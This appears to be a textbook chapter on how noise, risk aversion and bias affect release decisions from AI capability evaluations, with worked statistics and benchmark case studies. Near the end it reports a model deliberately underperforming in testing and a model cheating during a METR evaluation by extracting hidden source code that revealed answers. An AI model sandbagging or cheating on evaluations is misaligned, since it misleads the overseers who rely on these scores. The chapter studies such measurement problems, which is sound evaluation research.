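Weitzman argues that we may not need to add ambiguity aversion to the theory, because ordinary risk aversion already gives great weight to an unknown spread. In his model of climate change, today's consumption is 1, future consumption is C, and Y = ln C is the growth between them. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η is relative risk aversion. If Y is normal with a known standard deviation, the average of e^(−ηY) is finite.

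If people have to infer the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, their distribution for Y in Weitzman's model is a Student-t. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning the probability of extreme values falls much more slowly. As Y becomes more negative, its probability falls like a power of Y while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the average of e^(−ηY) is infinite. In principle, people would give up almost any amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

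To avoid infinities, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, which he ties to the value society places on its own survival. If η is 2 and that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If the value is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Under his *dismal theorem*, the value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value of survival rises. With any finite amount of data, the policy conclusion may then depend mainly on the value of survival, which nobody knows.

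In the running example, an unknown standard error doesn't have the same effect on a capability evaluation. However noisy the test is, the posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance of 100, and the tails of the posterior are no fatter than those of the normal prior. Capability on a scale from 0 to 100 also has a maximum.

The prior is a more likely source of trouble. If the developer estimated its standard deviation of 10 from a handful of earlier systems, a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom might describe their beliefs better. A new system would then have about a 1.5% chance of exceeding 70, compared with 0.13% under the normal distribution, and about a one in 500 chance of exceeding 90, compared with one in 3.5 million. The harm from a given level of capability may also have no obvious upper limit. Weitzman argues similarly that even if warming had a physical limit,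 the resulting damage would be almost unbounded for practical purposes. A longer test would do little to resolve that uncertainty.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tails must be fat enough for the utility function in question, and utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰. He also points out that the theorem includes no policy choice. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes may make expected welfare infinitely bad without affecting which policy is best.

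Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds the objection about utility convincing but not the one about policy. If a sacrifice today guaranteed a future gain, the sensible amount to sacrifice would be finite. But climate policy only changes the odds, and Millner shows that the infinite result can then return. In one version of his model, which uses Nordhaus's assumption about how damage rises with temperature, expected welfare is finite only if relative risk aversion is below 1.5. However, other risk-averse utility functions give finite answers even with fat tails.

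Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to technicalities. His original article had already conceded that limiting the possible losses easily removes the infinity, but he was concerned that the answer would then depend on the limit. Corey Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities people should consider when they make political decisions. If a developer assumes a maximum loss from a dangerous release, the release decision can likewise depend on that maximum. The developer should check whether doubling the maximum changes the decision, because if it does, the decision depends more on the assumed maximum than on the test score.

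### Whose risk aversion counts

The developer usually decides whether to release a system, but other people bear much of the risk. Shareholders with diversified investments may want the company to be close to risk-neutral, and limited liability can make it favor risk. Suppose the posterior mean is 52, so that releasing the system loses an expected $2 million, but the company's own losses are capped at $2 million and other people bear the rest. After the long test, the company would expect to lose about $200,000 by releasing. After the short test, it would expect to gain about $800,000, because the wider spread increases its possible gains while its losses remain capped. Noise therefore gives even a risk-neutral company a reason to release a system that it expects to do harm.

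A regulator acting for the public would count all the losses, but the right value of g would still depend on how many people shared them. Suppose the payoff is again $1 million per point, and each person affected has $50,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2.

| People who share the payoff equally | g | Action line, 100 items | Action line, 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 47.5 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 52 | 58 |
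| 1 million | 0.00004 | 52.5 | 60 |

This is Arrow and Lind's argument about spreading risk, and it fails if an attack takes a large share of everyone's wealth. With only 100 people, some losses would exceed a person's entire savings, so the formula is only approximate in that case. The difference between the rows still matters. If the harm would fall on one hospital's patients, a regulator who used the value of g for a whole country would set the threshold on the short test 20 points too high.

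People also differ in how risk-averse they are. Millner considers a society that combines its members' utility functions into one. Even if every member places a finite limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, the combined function may have no such limit. In some cases the most risk-averse people dominate the result, even if they make up a vanishingly small share of the population. Surveys of how much a typical person would pay to avoid a catastrophe may therefore be a poor guide to how risk-averse a regulator should be on everyone's behalf.

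## The case that noise matters even without risk aversion

Even a risk-neutral developer may have to treat a noisy test more cautiously than a precise one if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, or if harm rises at an increasing rate with capability. Noise also inflates the highest of several scores, even if each score is unbiased. Under fairly general conditions, an expected-utility maximiser with any attitude to risk cannot expect to do better with a noisier version of the same test.

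### Unequal costs of error

With linear payoffs, releasing a system at 51 is only slightly worse than releasing one at 49. Suppose instead that a system above the threshold of 50 can carry out an attack and one below it can't. Wrongly releasing a dangerous system costs $100 million, and wrongly restricting a safe one costs $1 million. The *loss ratio*, L, is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a wrong restriction, so here it is 100.

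Let p be the posterior probability that true capability exceeds 50. Releasing the system then costs an expected p × $100 million, and restricting it costs an expected (1 − p) × $1 million. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the developer should restrict when pL is greater than 1 − p, which gives

restrict if p > 1/(1 + L)

If releasing a dangerous system causes 100 times the loss of restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the system when there is more than about a 1% chance that it is dangerous. This threshold comes only from comparing average losses and doesn't assume risk aversion.

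*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer releases a model when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. In the running example, those odds are about 1 to 5 before any test, so the result would have to cut them by a factor of about 19 to justify release.

The rule also appears in other fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual sequence, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states it for approving manufacturing processes. Engineers often leave a *guard band*, a gap between the required limit and the point at which they act, to allow for measurement error. The manufacturing paper interprets guard bands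 as approximations to the loss-ratio rule.

If the posterior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation d, the rule becomes

release if μ ≤ T − zd

where T is the threshold and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of 1/(1 + L) in the upper tail. At a loss ratio of 100, z is 2.33. The posterior standard deviation is about 4.5 after the long test and 7.1 after the short one, so the guard band below 50 is 10.4 points or 16.5 points. Undoing the shrinkage converts these limits into raw scores.

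| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Highest posterior mean for release, 100 items | Highest posterior mean for release, 25 items | Action line, 100 items | Action line, 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44.0 | 40.6 | 45.0 | 41.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 39.6 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 27.0 |

Suppose a system scores 35. After the long test, the chance that its true score exceeds 50 is about 0.1%, so a developer with a loss ratio of 100 releases it. After the short test, that chance is about 3.8%. Releasing the system would then cost an expected $3.8 million and restricting it just under $1 million, so the developer restricts it. Over many systems drawn from the same prior, this developer would release about 48% after the long test and 18% after the short one, compared with 84% after a perfect test.

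This guard band grows with the posterior standard deviation, while the one from constant risk aversion grows with the variance. A developer with constant risk aversion and linear payoffs who also left 10.4 points after the long test would leave 26 after the short one, instead of 16.5.

The developer still has to choose a loss ratio, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten. The rule isn't very sensitive to this choice, because z rises slowly with the loss ratio. At a loss ratio of 1,000, z is 3.09, which lowers the highest acceptable posterior mean by a further 3.4 points on the long test and 5.4 on the short one. This low sensitivity depends on the posterior being close to normal in its tails.

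Fixed losses are also a simplification. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) adopts them because they are easy to interpret, but notes that the loss could vary continuously. If each point above 50 does 100 times as much harm as each point below it does good, the guard band is 1.72 standard deviations, or 7.7 points on the long test and 12.2 on the short one. This is narrower than with fixed losses because a system just over the threshold does little harm.

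### Harm that accelerates

Harm may also rise smoothly but faster and faster, with no jump at the threshold. Suppose it doubles with every 5 points of capability, so that a system at 60 does four times as much harm as one at 50. Harm is then proportional to e^(bθ), where b = (ln 2)/5 ≈ 0.139. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance v,

expected harm = (harm at μ) × e^(b²v/2)

The multiplier is 1.21 after the long test and 1.62 after the short one. It exceeds 1 because harm is a convex function of capability, so harm rises more when true capability is a few points above the estimate than it falls when true capability is the same amount below. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to a convex function instead of a concave one.

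After a score of 55 on the short test, the posterior mean is 47.5. There is only a 16% chance that the true capability is above 54.4, but that range accounts for half of the expected harm.

If releasing the system has a fixed benefit equal to the harm from a system at exactly 50, a risk-neutral developer should

release if μ ≤ 50 − bv/2

This limit is 48.6 for the long test and 46.5 for the short one. The developer should therefore restrict a system that scores 55 on the short test, even though they would have released it if harm were linear.

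Harm could accelerate in this way if an attack requires several steps. If an attack needs five successes in a row and the system's chance of success at each step equals its true capability, uncertainty raises the expected chance of a complete attack above the chance at the posterior mean. After a score of 55, the expected chance is about 7% higher with the long test and 23% higher with the short one. Noise has the opposite effect if the attacker has five tries and needs only one success. With the short test, the chance at the posterior mean is then 96%, and uncertainty lowers the expected chance to about 95%. A developer therefore needs some idea of how attackers would use the system before deciding whether noise calls for more or less caution.

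*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a framework for this kind of analysis. It separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, translates evidence about capability into harm along particular attack pathways, and compares forms of release by how much they reduce exposure. Under its calibration for cyber risk as of June 2026, the harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeds the proposed limit, and only internal use falls clearly below it. Using such a framework with a best estimate of capability instead of the whole posterior would leave out the multipliers of 1.21 and 1.62 in the example above.

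#### Telling convex harm from risk aversion

The release rule for convex harm has the same form as the rule for constant risk aversion, with b in place of g. An observer who saw only the developer's release decisions could not tell whether the developer was risk-neutral about convex harm or risk-averse about linear harm. Either one makes utility a curved function of capability, and the release decision depends on that function.

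A developer's other choices make it easier to tell risk aversion apart from harm that accelerates with capability. A risk-averse developer would prefer a certain loss of $10 million to an even chance of losing $20 million, while a risk-neutral developer would be indifferent between the two, however sharply harm accelerates with capability.

Changing the size of the stakes is another way to separate them. If twice as many people use the system, both its benefits and its harms may double. This leaves the risk-neutral developer's limit unchanged, but it doubles g, and therefore the guard band, for a developer with constant risk aversion. Sharing the losses among more people shrinks that developer's guard band, because it reduces the effect of risk aversion but not the expected harm.

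### Choosing the highest score

When people compare several scores and act on the highest, noise introduces a bias. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

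In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The overshoot shrinks when the true values differ, though more slowly than they first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard error apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, where the original article gave 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

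When five equally good systems are tested, the highest score exceeds their true capability by about 1.16 standard errors on average, or 5.8 points on the long test and 11.6 on the short one. Suppose a customer has a model with a known capability of 60 and is considering five new ones, each with a true capability of 55. After short tests with independent errors, there is an 84% chance that at least one new model scores above 60, compared with 31% if the customer had tested only one. A customer who takes such a score at face value would switch to a worse model.

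Real leaderboards show smaller effects. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. To estimate how much the top score was inflated, they repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full test. The adjustment lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

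That adjustment of 0.9 percentage points is only about half the standard error of a single score, partly because most of the 173 entries are too far behind to rank first by luck. The models also attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. The adjustment is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the test's top score during 2025.

Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score is 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with the largest overestimate on a test of only 50 tasks. To check their correction, they ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average size of the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for the luck of which tasks are in the test, so it can't remove inflation from other sources, such as training on the test questions.

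Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which applies the shrinkage in the running example to every candidate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar treatment published a year after theirs. Both treatments use hierarchical models, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of candidates. If the prior is right, the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction, regardless of the number of candidates. Even when the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, it can stop the customer in the example from giving up the better model.

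The same bias affects tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer tests five capabilities and restricts the system if any raw score exceeds 50. If the system is truly at 45 on all five, the chance of a false alarm is 58% with long tests and 84% with short ones, compared with 16% and 31% for a single capability. Noise can also make a dangerous system appear safe. If a developer builds five versions that are all truly at 55 and selects the one with the lowest score on the long test, that score will average 49.2, below the threshold.

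The loss-ratio rule can require a lower action line when there are more tests, even though more tests produce more false alarms. If any of the five capabilities could cause the $100 million loss, the chance that at least one of them exceeds 50 must stay below 1%. If the capabilities are independent and equally uncertain, each can have at most about a 0.2% chance of exceeding 50. On the long test, this lowers the highest acceptable posterior mean from 39.6 to 37.1.

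### Blackwell's theorem

These examples involve particular costs and choices, but Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studies when one test is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. The paper defines an experiment as a set of probability distributions over results, one for each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the decision-maker can use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the other.

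Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the less informative experiment by adding random noise to the result of the more informative one, without knowing the true state. Economists call this *garbling*. In the running example, the long test's error has a variance of 25 and the short test's has a variance of 100. A developer with the long test's score could add a random number with mean zero and variance 75 to get a score with the same distribution as the short test's. They could then follow any rule designed for the short test and do just as well, so the best rule for the long test must do at least as well as the best rule for the short one.

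This argument holds for any utility function. The 1951 paper also proved the converse for two possible states: if one experiment is more informative than another, the second is a garbled version of the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

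The table gives the most that three developers would pay for each test, in millions of dollars. The developers with linear payoffs gain or lose $1 million per point, as before.

| Developer | 25 items | 100 items | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, linear payoffs | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Risk-averse (g = 0.4), linear payoffs | 1.16 | 2.62 | 3.65 |
| Risk-neutral, fixed costs with a loss ratio of 100 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

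All three prefer the more precise test. A developer's dislike of noise is therefore no evidence that they are risk-averse.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives another example of how information can be valuable without separately assuming risk aversion. He compares an AI tool to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is long spans, so someone crossing it experiences an average of 6.8. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6, they should stay off the bridge. If they could see which spans were short, they could use only those. In his model, a user who knows where an AI tool is reliable can likewise benefit from a tool they would otherwise be right to reject.

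#### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem compares a test with a garbled version of itself, but many pairs of tests are not related this way. Suppose one test measures capability with a standard error of 5 points, and another shows only whether capability is above or below 50, but without error. The second test is better for deciding whether to release the system, but the first may be better for deciding how strict its safeguards should be.

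The decision-maker must also use the result well. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that a Bayesian who maximises expected utility is never worse off with a more informative test. For decision-makers who follow a fixed rule, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is not concave in the posterior. Expected loss is always concave when the decision-maker chooses the best action for every posterior, but it may not be under a fixed rule.

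A noisy test can be worse than no test when the person who acts on it has different priorities from the people affected by the decision. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) shows that a more informative signal can reduce welfare when some of the people who receive it are too willing to act. Suppose the public's loss ratio is 100, but the developer uses a ratio of 9 and so accepts a 10% chance of danger. Without a test, the chance is 16%, so the developer restricts the system, at an expected cost to the public of $0.84 million. With the short test, the developer sometimes releases systems that the public would want restricted, and the expected cost rises to about $2 million. With the long test it is about $1.1 million, still worse than no test. A perfect test would reduce it to zero. A regulator who can't change the developer's rule may therefore do harm by requiring a short test.

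Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that a single decision-maker can always ignore information, but in games with several players, more information can leave some or even all of them worse off. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) finds that extra information can hurt a player even when the game has only one equilibrium both with and without it.

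AI testing has a version of this problem because developers can learn from the tests. *Design*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, models an evaluator who publishes the tasks used in each round. Using more tasks makes each score more precise, but it also helps developers work out which kinds of task the evaluator prefers and train for those. The chapter also describes cases in which a developer prefers to disclose a noisy version of private information about its model, and everyone ends up better off than if it had disclosed nothing. In these cases noise is useful because it changes how other people behave. A developer who tests a system privately to decide whether to release it has no such reason to prefer a noisier score.

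### What risk aversion still explains

Someone who attributes caution about noisy tests to risk aversion could accept all of this and reply that the loss ratio partly reflects risk aversion. The costs of $100 million and $1 million are measured in dollars, and a risk-averse developer would consider the larger loss more than 100 times as bad as the smaller one.

Suppose the developer has constant risk aversion and would pay about $1 million to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose it $10 million. In utility terms, losing $100 million is then about 316 times as bad as losing $1 million. The highest acceptable chance of danger falls from 1% to about 0.3%, and the highest acceptable posterior mean falls from 39.6 to 37.8 on the long test and from 33.5 to 30.7 on the short one. With fixed costs, risk aversion affects this decision only by lowering the acceptable chance of danger, so the guard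 band still grows with the standard deviation. Risk aversion lowers the limits by 1.8 and 2.8 points, much less than the 10.4 and 16.5 points by which unequal costs had already lowered them.

Risk aversion does explain why the limit might depend on the size of the stakes. If both costs were a tenth as large, the loss ratio in money would still be 100, but the ratio in utility would fall from 316 to about 111. A risk-neutral developer would use the same limit in both cases.

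Risk aversion also explains why many people would accept a certain loss of $1 million to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Neither unequal error costs nor convex harm gives a reason for that preference, because the losses are already measured in dollars.

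## How large the noise is, and whether bias outweighs it

The developer in the running example knows that the two tests have standard errors of 5 and 10 points and no bias. Evaluators of real systems know much less. On some widely used tests, random error alone could reverse a decision. But evaluators have found faulty marking, leaked questions and disputed scoring choices with effects at least as large. A longer test would not fix these problems.

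### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

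METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with the length of the task as follows:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It then finds the h and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the whole test by resampling the original results. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each repetition, a program draws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It draws whole families first because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the refitted horizons.

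This gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 notes on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Later that month, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. That range still spans about two doublings, or about nine months of progress at METR's revised estimate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, a weakness the interval doesn't capture.

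Changing the tasks moved some models' estimates much further. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, as they should be if those intervals account properly for chance in which tasks were selected. The estimated doubling time since 2023 changed less, from 165 days to 131. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can therefore tolerate more noise in each model's horizon than someone who has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

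More capable models have made the problem worse again. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so when a model completes most of them, there are few failures from which to estimate its 50% point. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. The top of that interval is eight times the bottom, compared with about four times for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks.

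### Fixed questions and new ones

The size of the noise also depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. In a study published in February 2026, NIST researchers tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They calculated intervals for accuracy on the fixed questions and for generalized accuracy across all similar questions.

On GPQA-Diamond, NIST's *New Report* shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy, because they also account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

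In Miller's worked example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With 100 questions and ten attempts at each, the standard error is about 1.3 points for accuracy on those questions and 3.2 points for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions. If two such models score 5 points apart, the gap is 2.7 standard errors on the fixed questions but only 1.1 on the wider population, provided the models' success rates are uncorrelated across questions. If the same questions are hard for both models, some of the luck in which questions were sampled affects both scores equally, and the comparison is more precise.

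A developer worried about attacks on new software needs the generalized figure, since attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark.

NIST also found that tests with the same average score can have different kinds of noise. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tests, one of word problems about simple tables and one of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more between questions. Repeated attempts would therefore remove more of the noise from the logic test, while adding new questions would help more with the table test.

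### Noise in training decisions

Developers also rely on noisy scores while building a model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), studies a common shortcut for choosing between two sets of training data. A developer trains a small model on each set, then trains a large model on whichever set produced the better small one.

They used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the smaller models' scores on a benchmark put the pair in the same order as the largest models' scores did. The share of pairs in the same order is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*.

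Heineman and colleagues measured noise as the variation in one model's score between saved versions from the end of its training, not the variation due to which questions are in the test. They calculated it as the standard deviation of those scores divided by their average. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions. The researchers defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score.

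The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well by itself. The 63% figure may be a little too high, because Heineman and colleagues compared their measure of signal with about 20 others and adopted the one that gave the strongest correlation. They report that many of the others gave similar results.

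Noise also made it harder to predict a large model's score from those of smaller ones. Across 30 benchmarks, noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error for a 13-billion-parameter model. Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a shorter account of the same research, reports errors ranging from less than 0.1% on HellaSwag, a language test with little noise, to 15.7% on MBPP, a much noisier programming test.

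Ai2 could reduce the noise by dropping questions. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averages 57 subject tests, but the 16 with the highest signal-to-noise ratios were more useful for these decisions than all 57. However, a developer who cares about all 57 subjects would be accepting some bias in return for less noise.

Decision accuracy also can't reveal a bias that affects small and large models alike, because their scores come from the same benchmark. A benchmark with a faulty answer key could rank training datasets in the same wrong order at every model size.

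### Faulty marking and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task software engineering test whose top score Xu and colleagues adjusted for luck, also has marking faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

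They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In most of these, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them because of the flaws could score at most 83.6%, however good it was. That possible bias of 16.4 points is about nine times the standard error of a single score of 80%, which is about 1.8 points. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so it doesn't show how common such flaws are in the other 362.

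Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (6 points). Since marking errors lower scores and leaks raise them, nobody can tell whether the true capability of a model that scores 80% is higher or lower than that.

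OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

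There is also some evidence against widespread inflation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities from benchmarks whose results leading developers report, then compares these estimates with ones from other benchmarks. If developers were training for the benchmarks they report, their models should look better on those, but the difference was not much larger than the difference between random halves of the benchmarks. Noise of that size could hide a modest amount of inflation, and the comparison can't detect leaks that affect both the reported benchmarks and the others.

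Hidden questions are a more direct remedy for leaks. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on data developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Hidden questions can still have faulty answer keys.

### Elicitation and judges

An evaluator who gives a model poor instructions or tools will underestimate it. When METR moved to new testing software, it compared five models' results on the same old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly higher success rates with the old software, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were sensitive to prompts and tools. o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, a small difference compared with its original interval of 49 to 171 minutes. On the expanded set of tasks, the old and new software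 gave very similar horizons. But experienced evaluators built both, so the comparison doesn't show how much a careless evaluator could underestimate a model.

A model that deliberately underperforms during testing would also score below its true capability, however many items the test had.

Language models that mark open-ended answers can introduce errors that more questions won't remove. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine such judges gave to AI systems. Some judges consistently favored some systems over others. With a single judge,

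maximum reliability = V/(V + J)

where V is the variance due to real differences between systems and J is the variance due to judges' preferences for particular systems. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the maximum was 0.60 with all nine judges in the analysis and just under 0.80 with only the six current ones. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the maximum rose to 0.986. That method favored whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points, but evaluators can balance this by showing each pair in both orders.

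Judges can also be consistently lenient or harsh toward every system. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that these differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores at the default setting. A judge's leniency mostly cancels when a customer compares two products that it scored, but not when a developer compares one system's score with a fixed threshold.

Repeated scoring also has limited value. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) examined models that evaluate their own answers. Increasing the scoring rounds from 10 to 20 cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error in ranking the answers. These percentages may not apply to capability evaluations, because self-evaluation is a different task.

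### How to count cheating

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
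|---|---|---|
| Failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Most of that range is outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours that METR would have reported under its usual method. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would narrow each interval but would not settle how to treat the cheating.

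How to score cheating depends partly on the decision. A company deciding which tasks to delegate should count a stolen answer as a failure. For a developer worried about the system's ability to break into software, the theft may itself be evidence of that ability. Counting cheating as failure could also understate what the model can do honestly, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

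METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. In terms of the running example, METR relied mainly on its prior because the test provided so little information.

### Choice of tasks and choice of model

In March 2026, METR compared the uncertainty from its choice of tasks with the uncertainty from its statistical methods. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20%.

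| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range of 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually within 10% either way, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. Its published intervals already account for that choice, and reasonable alternatives to its methods generally gave results inside them. This is good evidence that noise can outweigh at least some kinds of bias when a test has few informative items.

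However, most of the changes to the methods lower the estimates, so their effects don't cancel. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Also adjusting for errors in the human times lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying too much on the adjusted figures, and suspects that the strong results on public tasks came from a few tasks that happened to suit the model.

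Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. If METR treated every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and for a model near the limit of the test, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Noise in the human times can bias horizon estimates upward. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true task length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so a model that completes them seems to have a longer horizon than it does. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This correction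 lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the uncertainty is large. Adding as much error as the data already contained had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

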